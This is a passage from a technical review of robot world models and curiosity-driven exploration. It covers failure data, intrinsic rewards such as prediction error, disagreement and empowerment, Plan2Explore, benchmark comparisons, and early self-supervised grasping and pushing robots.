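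The largest test on real robots comes from *WALL-SS* (2026), a world model from the Chinese company X Square Robot. According to 爱范儿, its developers kept recordings of missed grasps, slips, collisions, recoveries and moments when a person took over. They then ran five versions of a policy on six tasks, from 20 matching starting positions each, both in the model and on real robots. The outcomes matched in 527 of 600 pairs, and the success rates had a correlation of 0.93. The model also had a new architecture and a new kind of memory, so these results can't be attributed to the failure recordings alone.

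Ma and colleagues make a case for passive data instead. Adding general videos of physical events to robot demonstrations raised their model's average score from 0.565 to 0.614, while adding recordings from other robots raised it only to 0.594. But the gain from passive video came mainly from a measure of how stable the picture's texture was, on which a frozen picture would score very well. Ma and colleagues also found that models that do well on this measure tend to be worse at judging policies. The average of the other six measures fell slightly, so this is weak evidence that more video could replace failures.

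Xu and colleagues provide the best evidence that failures matter, because they used a real robot arm and Ctrl-World, the model the Princeton team also started from. They adapted the model to their laboratory using successful demonstrations. In 65 of its 71 predictions for failed attempts to move a cup, the predicted images then looked more like recordings of success than recordings of failure.

The researchers then deliberately altered successful demonstrations so that they would fail, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the cup too soon. The real arm carried out the altered movements, so the recordings show real outcomes. One copy of the model was trained on 90 of these failures, 24 altered attempts that still succeeded and 31 ordinary successes. Another was trained for just as long on only the 31 ordinary successes. When tested on 30 new failures, the copy trained only on successes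 predicted something like success 27 times, compared with 10 times for the copy that had also trained on failures. In the first of the two rounds of testing, adding only the 24 altered successes to the ordinary ones did not change how often the model made this mistake.

A model could also reduce its false successes by predicting failure for everything. On one set of simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues' model gave only 2.5% of failures a high chance of success, but it wrongly rejected 99% of the successes. The repaired model of the real arm didn't have this problem. The repair greatly changed its predictions for failing actions but had little effect on those for successful ones.

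The kind of failure seems to matter too. In simulation, Xu and colleagues compared training on 140 spoiled demonstrations with training on 140 of a policy's own failures, keeping the number of successes and the length of training the same. The model scored successful actions higher than failing ones by 0.124 after training on the spoiled demonstrations and by 0.014 after training on the policy's own failures. The test consisted of more spoiled demonstrations, which gave that method an advantage. Spoiled demonstrations may still work better because each begins exactly like a successful one, so the training data contain two different actions in the same situation, with different results. The Princeton arm rarely met exactly the same situation twice, and it could not choose the action that would make the most informative contrast.

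## How a robot with no task can choose what to try

A spoiled demonstration makes an informative contrast because a person decided in advance what to spoil. A robot playing alone needs its own rule for finding such contrasts. The usual approach is to give it an *intrinsic reward*, which the robot computes from its own experience instead of from success at a task. Reinforcement learning can then train a policy to collect this reward, just as it would train one to score points in a game. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total reward at time $t$ as

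$$r_t = r_t^{\text{e}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{i}}$$

where $r_t^{\text{e}}$ is the reward from the task, $r_t^{\text{i}}$ is the intrinsic reward, and $\beta$ sets how much the intrinsic reward counts. When the robot has no task, the first term is always zero, so the intrinsic reward alone determines what the robot learns to try.

### Rewarding surprise

The oldest of these rewards is *prediction error*. The robot predicts what it will observe after an action, takes the action, and gets more reward the more wrong it was:

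$$r_t^{\text{i}} = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $f$ is the prediction and $\phi(x_{t+1})$ is a summary of the next camera image. A robot with this reward will keep pulling at a towel while it predicts the results poorly. As its predictions improve, the reward shrinks, and the robot moves on to the blocks.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this reward in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games, without showing the agents the score. Comparing raw pixels worked badly, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. Comparing summaries from a network trained to infer which action had come between two images worked better. With these summaries, agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, losing brings back the familiar full wall of bricks, so the agent learned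 to stay alive. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies eventually became long enough to break the game's emulator.

Burda and colleagues think the curious agent's success may be partly due to game designers, who arrange games so that new sights and progress tend to go together. A robot's surroundings, such as a kitchen, aren't arranged that way. In some games, such as *Ice Hockey*, the curious agent did worse than random play.

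### The noisy television

Suppose a robot finds a television on which every pixel is black (0) or white (1) according to the toss of a fair coin. If the robot predicts the value $q$ for a pixel, its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}q^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)^2 = \tfrac{1}{4} + \left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

The second term reflects *epistemic uncertainty*, which is uncertainty that more data would remove. The first term comes from the coin, and no amount of data will reduce it. Even the best prediction, 0.5, leaves an error of 0.25 per pixel. A robot rewarded for prediction error stops getting reward from a drawer once it can predict it, but it always gets 0.25 per pixel from the television, so it keeps watching.

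Burda and colleagues built this trap in a simulated maze of nine rooms by adding a television and an action that changed its channel at random. The agents took much longer to learn to reach the exit, although some eventually did. The summaries that had helped in Atari did not prevent the problem. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that these summaries are meant to keep only what the agent can affect, which excludes a television that is simply on but not one that the agent controls with a remote.

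Many robots will meet something like a screen of coin flips. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a bunch of keys. The way the keys fall isn't truly random, but it is so hard to predict where each one will land that a robot could go on shaking them indefinitely.

**Learning progress** was the first proposed solution. It rewards the reduction in error that comes from training on an experience:

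$$r_t^{\text{i}} = e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}$$

where $e_{\text{before}}$ and $e_{\text{after}}$ are the model's prediction errors on that experience before and after the training step. A robot with this reward should favour things it is currently getting better at, and leave both the mastered drawer and the hopeless television.

Progress is hard to measure. Suppose the robot predicts 0.5, the pixel turns out white, and a training step moves the prediction to 0.6. The error on that flip falls from 0.25 to 0.16, which looks like progress, but the expected error on the next flip rises from 0.25 to 0.26.

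Hou and colleagues train a second network to predict how large the previous model's error would typically be in a given situation, so that progress isn't judged by a single flip. The robot is rewarded when the current model's error is smaller than that prediction. For the television, the two errors are equal on average, so the reward averages zero. They prove that, under a simple kind of random noise, a version of this reward is zero exactly when the robot has learned nothing.

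**Disagreement** takes a different approach. The robot trains several models, each starting from different random weights and seeing a different sample of the data. It gets a reward when their predictions $f_1, \dots, f_K$ differ from their average $\bar{f}$:

$$r_t^{\text{i}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert f_k(x_t, a_t) - \bar{f}(x_t, a_t) \rVert^2$$

The models have little data about an untried drawer, so their predictions differ. Their predictions for the television also differ at first, but with more flips they all settle near 0.5. If each model averages its own resampled set of $n$ flips, the variance between their predictions is about $0.25/n$. That is 0.01 after 25 flips and 0.0001 after 2,500, while the prediction error is still 0.25. A robot that seeks disagreement therefore leaves the television. Pathak and colleagues found the same pattern with neural networks and images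 of handwritten digits. The reward for random changes fell almost to zero when it was based on disagreement but stayed high when it was based on prediction error.

### Disagreement and information gain

Disagreement is an estimate of something more basic, the *information gain* from an action. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, write it as

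$$\text{information gain} = H(y \mid x, a) - H(y \mid x, a, w)$$

where $x$ is the current situation, $a$ is the action, $y$ is a summary of the next image, $w$ stands for the unknown facts about how the world works, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the robot's total uncertainty about what it will see. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew $w$.

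If a drawer is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, the robot has one bit of uncertainty about what will happen when it pulls. It would have none if it knew whether the drawer was locked, so pulling gains one bit of information. The robot also has one bit of uncertainty about a television pixel, but complete knowledge of the television would not reduce it, so watching gains no information.

Sekar and colleagues assume the same amount of noise everywhere, which makes the second term constant, so they can use the spread of the ensemble's predictions as a stand-in for the first. The substitution isn't exact, and networks with the same design and similar data can share a mistake, which the robot then has no reason to check.

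Pathak and colleagues tested disagreement on a real Sawyer arm with three objects on a table. For each action, the arm chose a point, an angle, and whether to push or grasp, which gave it about 1.6 million options. After 700 interactions, the researchers gave it objects it had never seen. About 67% of its actions touched one, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an arm trained on prediction error.

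The reward doesn't explain all of that gap, because the two trained arms also learned in different ways. Prediction error depends on what happens after an action, so a policy has to learn to seek it by trial and error. Disagreement depends only on the models' predictions, so the researchers could calculate directly how to change an action to increase it. In a simulated version of the task, this direct training was about ten times as fast as trial and error with the same disagreement reward. People also helped the arm by replacing the objects after 100 interactions or when none were left in front of it.

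Noise can still distract an agent that seeks disagreement. Hou and colleagues simulated a car in a valley and added an action that froze the car and returned random readings. They measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent covered, averaging five runs:

| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (Hou and colleagues' version) | 77% | 67% |
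| Disagreement | 91% | 61% |
| Prediction error on learned summaries | 91% | 13% |

Noise hurt disagreement far less than prediction error, but disagreement still lost a third of its coverage. The networks take time to settle on the average, and until they do, the robot gets a reward for noise. Learning progress did slightly better than disagreement when there was noise and worse when there was none, but its results varied so much between runs that its lead could be chance.

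A robot that explores whatever it is most uncertain about may spend its time on things nobody cares about. *Batch Exploration with Examples for Scalable Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a real Franka arm at a desk with a drawer. The situations where the robot's predictive models disagreed most did not involve the drawer. When people supplied example images to guide the exploration, the arm interacted with the drawer about ten times as often. Other researchers add a reward for touch or have a language model propose goals.

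### Learning how much error will remain

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) uses a single world model, rather than an ensemble, and a second network, the *critic*, to separate error that training can reduce from error that it can't. The critic predicts how much error will remain after training.

They start from an ambitious reward: after every training step, the agent should get credit for the total reduction in error across everything it has visited so far. Calculating this would mean testing the model on its entire history at every step. But the sum simplifies if future rewards count as much as immediate ones. If the error on one experience falls from 8 to 5, then to 3, then to 1, the improvements of 3, 2 and 2 add up to 7, which is just the first error minus the last. Over a whole run of $T$ steps, the total is

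$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \left( e_t^{\text{now}} - e_t^{\text{end}} \right)$$

Here $e_t^{\text{now}}$ is the model's error on the experience at step $t$ when it happens, and $e_t^{\text{end}}$ is its error on the same experience at the end of training. The agent can't know the final error in advance, so the critic supplies an estimate, $c_t$:

$$r_t^{\text{i}} = e_t^{\text{now}} - c_t$$

After each action, the program measures the model's error, trains the model on what happened, and measures the error again. It trains the critic to predict this second error. For a television pixel, the error stays at 0.25, so the critic learns to predict 0.25 and the reward is zero. For an untried drawer, the first error might be 0.9 and the critic's estimate 0.1, so the reward is 0.8.

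The critic only has to learn how hard something is to predict, which is easier than learning to predict it. Its mistakes about noise also tend to correct themselves. If it underestimates the noise in the television, the reward stays high, so the agent keeps going back, and each visit gives the critic another example to learn from.

Bhaskara and Wang tested the method in a simulated grid of 900 cells. In half of them, the agent always saw the same 200-pixel pattern for a given cell. In the other half, every pixel was a new coin flip on every visit. The table gives the model's average error on the predictable half after 35,000 steps, over five runs:

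| How the agent chose where to go | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Least-visited cells | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| At random | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise level | 1.74 |

An agent that predicted 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.25} = 7.07$. The error-seeking agent did no better, so it had learned essentially nothing about the predictable half. Three of the exploration rules did worse than wandering at random. *Random network distillation*, which came closest to Curiosity-Critic, rewards the agent for failing to predict the output of a fixed, untrained network. The agent's predictions improve as it revisits a place, so the reward works like a rough count of visits. This method worked here when the network received the agent's position,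 but when the network received the pixels, the final error was 6.84.

The critic's estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true value by step 400. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 71% of its time in the predictable half, compared with 43% for the random agent.

Bhaskara and Wang deliberately left out ensembles, so their experiment doesn't show whether a critic works better than disagreement. They also point out that the critic's baseline includes any error that the model being trained can't remove. Ignoring such error is an efficient use of a small network, but it could be a problem for robot play. A robot whose model was too weak to learn how objects slip would treat slips as noise and avoid them, even though slips are among the events that matter most.

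### Rewarding variety or control

The rewards so far depend on how well the robot predicts. *State entropy* depends only on where it goes. If $d^\pi(s)$ is the share of time that the policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, the aim is to maximise

$$H(d^\pi) = -\sum_s d^\pi(s) \log d^\pi(s)$$

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, describe this as visiting states as uniformly as possible. If a gripper divides its time equally between the four corners of a table, the entropy of its position is 2 bits. If it spends 97% of its time in one corner and 1% in each of the others, the entropy is 0.24 bits. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) gives the reward for each step as $r_t^{\text{i}} = -\log p(s_{t+1})$, which is larger for states the agent has rarely visited.

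This reward should increase coverage, though a robot can visit every corner without trying every action in each one. It also keeps rewarding the robot for going to a rarely visited corner even if the robot can already predict everything there. The robot can get stuck watching the television with this reward too, if it treats each screen of random pixels as a new state.

Estimating how often an agent visits each state can take many repeated runs. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Kulkarni, 2026) avoids these runs with a method based on eigenvectors, and shows that it performs competitively in grid worlds without randomness. States seen through a camera never repeat exactly, so programs for robots have to estimate how unusual a state is, for example from its distance to similar earlier ones.

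*Empowerment* measures how much control the robot has over what happens next. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) defines it for a state $s_t$ as

$$\mathfrak{E}(s_t) = \max_{p(a_t)} I(a_t; s_{t+1} \mid s_t)$$

Empowerment is the greatest possible *mutual information* between a robot's actions and later states, meaning the most an observer could learn about which action the robot chose by seeing the result. If eight commands reliably lead to eight different results, empowerment is 3 bits. If the arm is jammed and every command leads to the same result, empowerment is zero, as *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes. A television showing coin flips doesn't increase empowerment if the robot's actions have no effect on what it shows.

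A robot seeking empowerment moves to positions that keep its options open. It might pick up the carrot, because it could then put the carrot in many places, and stay away from a corner where its arm could get stuck. *Empowerment* (2013) makes clear that the probabilities $p(a_t)$ in the formula describe what the robot *could* do from each state, not what it actually does. The robot compares the states within reach and moves to the one with the highest empowerment.

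This reward takes a lot of computation to calculate. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes an agent that looks five steps ahead with up to nine actions at each step, which can mean 59,049 sequences from a single position. The calculation also requires a model of what each action does, which a playing robot is still trying to learn. And a robot can have plenty of control without learning anything new. For example, a simulated agent in Mantiuk and colleagues' experiment that sought only control never left its starting state.

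### Exploring in imagination

An agent that seeks prediction error discovers how surprising something is only after it has happened. It then learns to go back there, although the surprise has already worn off. Sekar and colleagues' system, *Plan2Explore*, tries to find surprises in advance. The recipe has five steps:

1. The agent records a few episodes of random movement.
2. It trains a world model on everything recorded so far. The model compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how an action will change them.
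3. It trains five small networks on the same recordings to predict a summary of the next image.
4. Inside the world model, it imagines the results of many sequences of actions and trains a policy to reach situations where the five networks disagree.
5. It runs this policy in the environment, adds the new recordings to the old ones, and returns to step 2.

Step 4 works because the agent can calculate how much its models disagree without knowing what will really happen. If they make different predictions about a place several steps away, the agent can head there even though it has never been there before.

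After exploration, a person supplies a reward for a task, such as running. The agent labels its old recordings with that reward, learns to predict it, and trains a new policy in imagination. It can then attempt the task without having practised it, which researchers call *zero-shot* performance.

Sekar and colleagues tested this on 20 simulated tasks in which the agent's only input was camera images and scores could reach about 1,000. After 3.5 million steps of exploration, Plan2Explore's zero-shot average was 564. Exploring by prediction error gave 489 and exploring at random gave 342. Dreamer, an agent with the same basic design that received each task's reward throughout training, averaged 695.

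Results on individual tasks varied widely around the average. On making a cheetah-like figure run, Plan2Explore scored 784, compared with less than 1 for random exploration. On making a four-legged robot walk, Plan2Explore scored 183, while Dreamer scored 921. On turning an object with a finger, random exploration beat both Plan2Explore and Dreamer.

Planning ahead seems to have made a large difference. After a million steps of exploration and then 150,000 steps of practice, Plan2Explore averaged 644 across eight tasks, while a version that could plan only one step beyond its past experience averaged 259.

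Another test helps show whether varied play teaches more than repeating one task. Sekar and colleagues trained Dreamer only to make the cheetah run forward, then used its world model to train policies for running backward and for flipping in both directions. These policies did about as badly as policies based on random exploration. A million steps of running forward may contain very little evidence about what happens when the legs push the other way. Plan2Explore's model worked well for all four tasks.

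### Twenty-four rewards compared

Researchers usually test a new reward against a handful of others, each with its own learning program, so it's hard to tell whether the reward or the program made the difference. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) puts 24 intrinsic rewards into a single framework based on DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer. Nine rewarded curiosity, including prediction error, disagreement and learning progress. Four were based on entropy. The other eleven rewarded *competency*, the ability to produce distinct results on purpose, and included several versions of empowerment. Each reward affected the world model only through the experience it led the agent to collect.

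The researchers also compared three ways for the world model to learn its internal summary, or *representation*. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct the current observation. NE-Dreamer learns to predict a summary of the next observation, much as V-JEPA 2 predicts summaries instead of pixels. R2-Dreamer learns to match its internal state to a summary of the current observation, while keeping the numbers in that summary from duplicating one another.

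The first test used 25 control tasks in which simulated bodies balance, walk or reach. The agents sensed mainly the positions and movements of their own joints, explored for a million steps, and then attempted each task without practice. Only DreamerV3 ran the full set. Curiosity methods did best as a group, and disagreement was among the best individual methods. Many methods matched an agent trained on the task itself.

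The second test used Craftax, a faster version of Crafter, the game in which Lidayan and colleagues compared people with AI agents. After five million steps of exploration from images, the best method scored only 51% as much as an agent trained on the game's rewards. Plain prediction error did particularly well, but many of the entropy and competency methods that had helped with the control tasks did no better than random exploration.

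To test transfer, Keller and colleagues also let agents explore in an environment meant for teaching a two-legged figure to stand, then tested the agents' models on standing, walking and running. Some curious agents' models worked about as well as direct training on these tasks. Competency methods did much worse when the agents had only camera images. The best representation depended on the input. R2-Dreamer could do very well with joint sensors, while DreamerV3 suited curiosity and entropy methods with images.

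The test closest to robot play used a simulated Franka arm in a kitchen. Random network distillation led to success on the microwave task every time, but no intrinsic reward produced a model that could open the hinged cabinet. Only one reward led to any success with the bottom burner, and its success rate was 20%.

**Adaptation.** In the last set of tests, the agents kept their world models and recordings but had to learn the task afresh with limited practice. The best method in Craftax was *Never Give Up*, which multiplies a state's novelty within the current episode by its novelty over the agent's lifetime. It scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps of practice, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch without exploration. That agent would have needed about 3.1 million steps to reach the same score.

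That is a sixfold reduction in steps on the task, but with the five million steps of exploration included, the curious agent used 5.5 million steps to get where the other would have been after 3.1 million. Exploration on this scale is worthwhile only if the same model serves several tasks, or if steps without a task are much easier to collect than steps with one.

Keller and colleagues conclude that curiosity combined with reconstruction is the strongest approach overall. They converted each method's rank into a score from 0 to 100 and averaged the four best methods in each family. Curiosity scored 83, entropy 65 and competency 53. They chose those methods, and the best representation for each family, using the same results they then reported. Selecting the best four favored curiosity over entropy, because it excluded curiosity's five weakest methods but none of entropy's four. The ranking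 also changes with the measure. Averaged over nine adaptation settings, the entropy method Proto-RL improved on starting from scratch by 25.8% of the task-trained score, compared with 23.8% for Never Give Up, 19.8% for disagreement and 17.7% for plain prediction error.

More complicated versions of a reward often did no better. Two elaborations of disagreement and two of prediction error each gained less than the simple version of the same reward. An engineer choosing a reward for a real robot could reasonably start with a simple one.

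All of these results come from simulation, including those for the Franka arm. A simulated arm does not wear out, and a program can return every object to its place instantly. Craftax has no physical contact, and the walking figures never handle objects like towels, which fold differently every time. Keller and colleagues list more varied manipulation and transfer to real robots as future work. Their comparison is good evidence that the choice of reward affects what a world model is useful for, but weak evidence about which reward would work best on a real robot.

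### Why a good predictor may still act badly

Keller and colleagues varied how long a policy trained in imagination before its first real practice. For the walking figure, more imagined training improved both its first attempts and its later learning. In Craftax, increasing the training from 5,000 updates to 50,000 improved first attempts but made later learning worse. With 500,000 updates, first attempts improved no further and later learning was much worse.

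One proposed explanation is that the model may predict familiar situations well but represent the next stage of the game poorly. A policy trained in such a model gets very good at what the model already covers. If the model's training data includes plenty of wood but hardly any stone tools, more imagined practice makes the agent focus more on collecting wood. The agent is then less likely to try the actions in the real game that would provide the missing data about stone tools.

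Average accuracy can also be misleading because a robot plans by choosing the actions with the best predicted results. Suppose a robot has 100 ways to grasp a cup. Ninety-nine of them work 60% of the time, and the model predicts this correctly. The last one never works, but the model predicts that it always does. The model is right about 99 of the 100 grasps, but a robot that picks the grasp with the highest predicted success rate will fail every time. In work at Princeton, policies exploited errors of this kind while training inside a world model.

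Exploration can correct such an error if the robot tries the bad grasp and records the failure. A disagreement reward encourages the robot to try it only if the models disagree about that grasp. If all five models make the same wrong prediction, the error will go undetected until the robot uses the grasp for a task or tries it by chance.

A robot can sometimes complete a task even when its model is less accurate. In the experiment with the real Franka arm and the drawer, the model trained on disagreement-seeking exploration was less accurate about the drawer than the one trained on guided exploration. The robot using it still closed the drawer occasionally, because moving the arm in roughly the right direction was sometimes enough.

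## Whether unguided exploration is too slow

None of the rewards Keller and colleagues tested in their simulated kitchen produced a model that could open the hinged cabinet. A robot exploring by itself has to come across the handle, grip it and pull the right way, which may take a very long time. The objection that exploration is too slow combines two claims, that a robot acting at random rarely touches anything and that it almost never does many things in the right order.

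### How long random actions take

Suppose a gripper can reach anywhere in a space 50 cm long, 50 cm wide and 30 cm high, and can touch a carrot only from inside a 6 cm cube around it. The cube takes up

$$\frac{6^3}{50 \times 50 \times 30} = \frac{216}{75{,}000} \approx 0.3\%$$

of the space. If the gripper moves to a random position every ten seconds, it will reach the carrot about once an hour. The rest of the hour produces recordings of an arm moving through air.

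This figure depends heavily on the setup. Objects rest on tables, so an engineer can raise the chance of a touch to 36 in 2,500, or 1.4%, by keeping the gripper within 6 cm of the surface. At that rate the robot touches something every 12 minutes, and more objects would shorten the wait further. But to grasp an object, the gripper also has to be at a suitable angle and close at the right moment.

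Suppose a chore takes 20 choices, each with two options, and the robot finds out only at the end whether it got them all right. There are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible sequences. A robot that guesses needs about a million tries on average, which takes 121 days at ten seconds a try. With 30 choices, it would take 340 years.

Adding robots helps with contact but can't make up for the extra choices in longer chores. A hundred arms would get through the 20-choice chore in just over a day but would need more than three years for the 30-choice chore.

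The calculation assumes that the robot learns nothing along the way. If it could tell after each choice whether it had chosen correctly, it would need about two tries per choice, or 40 in total, which would take less than seven minutes. The time a long chore takes therefore depends mostly on whether the robot gets any feedback before the end.

### Robots that collected their own data

Between 2015 and 2018, several teams let real robots practise for weeks with very little human help. Their engineers made contact far more common than it is in the calculation.

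In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, Pinto and Gupta (2015) had a two-armed Baxter robot try to grasp objects from a set of 150 scattered over a table. A program compared the camera image with the empty background to find regions that contained something. The robot chose a random point in one of these regions and a random angle, tried to grasp there, and used force sensors to check whether it was holding anything. It made about 50,000 attempts in 700 hours.

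Of the roughly 40,000 random grasp attempts, 8% succeeded. The researchers trained a network to predict which grasps would work and used it to choose about 7,000 more, of which 38% succeeded. The final system picked up unfamiliar objects 66% of the time. Adding some 2,000 grasps chosen with the network improved its predictions more than adding 20,000 random ones. Passive data also helped. A network that had first learned to classify photographs predicted 77% of test grasps correctly, compared with 65% for one that started from scratch.

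Baxter averaged about 50 seconds per grasp, so the estimate of ten seconds a try is optimistic. At that pace, completing the 20-choice chore by guessing would take about 20 months.

For *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) at Google ran between 6 and 14 robot arms at a time and collected about 800,000 grasp attempts in two months. Each arm reached into a bin of household and office objects. About half the attempts used random movements, which picked something up 10% to 30% of the time, depending on the objects. The rest used the latest version of a network that predicted from the camera image whether a movement would end in a successful grasp.

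The finished system failed to grasp unfamiliar objects 20% of the time, compared with 69% for random grasping and 35% for a hand-designed system. It also learned a different grip for soft objects such as sponges, pressing one finger into the middle.

The team also trained networks on only the earlier part of the data to see how much the skill required. In a test where the arm emptied a bin, the failure rate was 47.5% with about an eighth of the data, 36.7% with a quarter, 25% with half and 17.5% with all of it. If that trend continued, halving the failure rate again would take roughly four times as many grasps. All the practice took place on flat surfaces, so Levine and colleagues didn't expect the skill to carry over well to shelves.

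Even 800,000 tries is a small number for long sequences. If the Google arms had used all of them to guess at one chore that took 20 choices with two options each, they would have had a 53% chance of getting it right at least once.

### From one skill to a general model

A network that predicts successful grasps is useful only for grasping. Two teams at Berkeley used similar data to train models that could be used for many goals.

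In *Learning to Poke by Poking*, Agrawal, Nair and colleagues (2016) had a Baxter robot poke 16 objects more than 100,000 times over 400 hours. They used a depth camera to find points on the objects to poke because, they explain, most random pokes would hit only air. The direction and length of each poke were random.

The researchers trained two networks together. The *inverse model* had to identify the robot's poke from images taken before and after it. The *forward model* had to predict a summary of the second image from the first image and the poke. To move an object, the researchers gave the inverse model the current image and a picture of the goal. The robot carried out the poke the model output, took a new picture and repeated the process.

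With this method, the robot pushed objects, including unfamiliar ones, much further than a single poke could. It failed when an obstacle stood in the way because it always chose the poke that seemed to lead most directly to the goal, so it pushed the obstacle along too. Going around an obstacle takes only a very short sequence of pokes, but even that requires some planning.

Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Foresight*, added planning. Their robot recorded about 20,000 sequences of pushing and 15,000 in which it could also use its gripper. It practised on hundreds of objects, which people swapped from time to time. The team trained a model to predict how each part of the camera image would move after a series of actions. A user could then click on a point on an object and on the place where it should go, $d_g$. The robot searched for the actions that minimised

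$$c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{d}_t - d_g \rVert$$

where $\hat{d}_t$ is the point's predicted position after $t$ steps. It carried out the first action and planned again. Because the formula measures distance at every step, the robot can plan towards a goal that is too far away to reach within one plan.

This robot learned only to push and drag from simple random actions, because they rarely lifted an object or folded a cloth. The team therefore added a reflex, inspired by infants' grasping reflex, that closed the gripper whenever the wrist came close to the table. About 20% of the recordings with rigid objects then included some kind of grasp.

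The researchers used a single model for 16 tasks that involved pushing, grasping or folding cloth. The robot succeeded in 75% of trials, compared with 18.75% for a hand-written program that grasped the object and carried it to the target. A model trained only on towels could also predict how a pair of shorts would fold.

The robot did worse on longer tasks. In a separate test, it successfully pushed objects 15 cm 83% of the time. At 30 cm, it succeeded 66% of the time when it tracked the object with a learned method, and 20% when it relied on the model's predictions of where the object had gone. Ebert and colleagues write that their tasks were of medium duration and usually involved one or two objects, and that longer-term planning remained an open problem.

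### Why many robots learn from people instead

By this arithmetic, a robot might need months of guessing to find the complete correct sequence for a 20-choice chore, which a person can demonstrate once in a few minutes. That may be one reason so much later work used demonstrations, though it isn't a full explanation. These results don't rule out robots learning from their own data.

Demonstrations also help when success is hard to measure. Baxter's force sensors could detect whether it was holding an object, but no simple sensor can detect whether a shirt is folded neatly. *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) lists demonstrations, simulation and fleets of robots among the common ways to avoid slow trial and error on real machines.

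The early robots also needed engineering specific to each skill. A reflex that closes the gripper near the table makes grasping more common, but it won't help a robot unscrew a jar. Researchers who want robots to explore on their own need a more general way to bring them into contact with objects.

### Curiosity about touch

One approach is to reward uncertainty about touch more than uncertainty about anything else. Iten, Proshkin and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction*, point out that a gripper just above an object is in nearly the same position as one pressing into it, but only the pressing gripper gets information about grasping. Their system, TACEX, uses disagreement between several predictive models, as Pathak and colleagues did. Ordinary disagreement combines uncertainty from all the senses, so an arm can earn plenty of reward by waving about in unfamiliar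 parts of the air. TACEX measures disagreement for each sense separately:

$$r^{\text{i}} = \lambda\left(\omega_v \lVert \sigma_v \rVert + \omega_\tau \lVert \sigma_\tau \rVert + \omega_z \lVert \sigma_z \rVert\right)$$

Here $\sigma_v$ measures the models' disagreement about what the robot will see, $\sigma_\tau$ their disagreement about the forces on its fingertips, and $\sigma_z$ their disagreement about a learned summary of its state. The weights $\omega$ set how much each kind of disagreement counts, and $\lambda$ scales the whole reward. If only $\omega_\tau$ is above zero, the robot gets no reward for unfamiliar sights. Once the models all predict that the touch sensors will read zero in empty air, it gets no reward for hovering there either.

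The researchers tested this in simulation with a gripper and one object. Agents whose reward included touch spent more time grasping the object, while agents rewarded for other kinds of disagreement rarely interacted with it. The touch-seeking agents also handled the object more than an agent learning the pick-and-place task directly from a reward given only near the target.

To test whether the recordings were useful, the team added the pick-and-place reward to the old data and trained policies on it without any more practice. Policies trained on touch-driven data generally did better than those trained on data from the other kinds of exploration.

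With four objects, the agent rewarded only for touch spent nearly all its time on one of them. Adding vision to the reward spread its grasps over the equivalent of about two objects, but its pick-and-place results were slightly worse. An agent that has found one interesting object may neglect the others, which is a problem if it is meant to explore many objects.

Touch also helped a VLA that had already learned from demonstrations. Iten and colleagues left the VLA unchanged and trained a small network to choose its starting noise, much as the Princeton team did with its policies. On each of five simulated household tasks, rewarding uncertainty about both touch and vision gave the highest average final score. In the wider set of eight tasks, adding a curiosity reward sometimes distracted from the task, perhaps because the VLA was already trying enough different things.

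TACEX has not yet run on a real robot. Real touch sensors are noisy and wear out, and the researchers haven't shown that their method can tell a faulty sensor from an interesting contact. If it can't, the robot could keep exploring a faulty sensor's random readings, as in the noisy television problem.

Pathak and colleagues showed that curiosity can lead a real Sawyer arm to touch objects often, even when the reward doesn't use touch. But each of the arm's actions was a whole push or grasp, so it didn't have to find objects through thousands of small joint movements.

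### How much time curiosity saves

Two other simulations compare learning speeds more directly. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025) reports the Okinawa experiment on curiosity and language. The simulated robot had two wheels and an arm, and had to follow commands such as "push red cube". It practised 60 of the 180 possible commands, and the researchers tested it on the other 120.

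After 60,000 rounds of training, robots with full curiosity carried out 85.1% of the unpractised commands, compared with 41% for robots without it. The robots without curiosity reached 80.8% after 120,000 rounds. Curiosity roughly halved the training required, but it wasn't essential. All the robots also got a reward for obeying the command, and a simulated tutor named any goal they reached by accident. Tinker and colleagues call the learning relatively slow.

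*Learning to See through Action* (Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of curiosity in simulated robot arms. One rewarded the arm for reaching views that its vision model couldn't reproduce well. The other, called DySCOVER, added a reward for movements whose results were harder to predict than usual. After about 4 million steps, DySCOVER's vision model was as accurate as the simpler method's after 10 million. Random movement gave the worst results.

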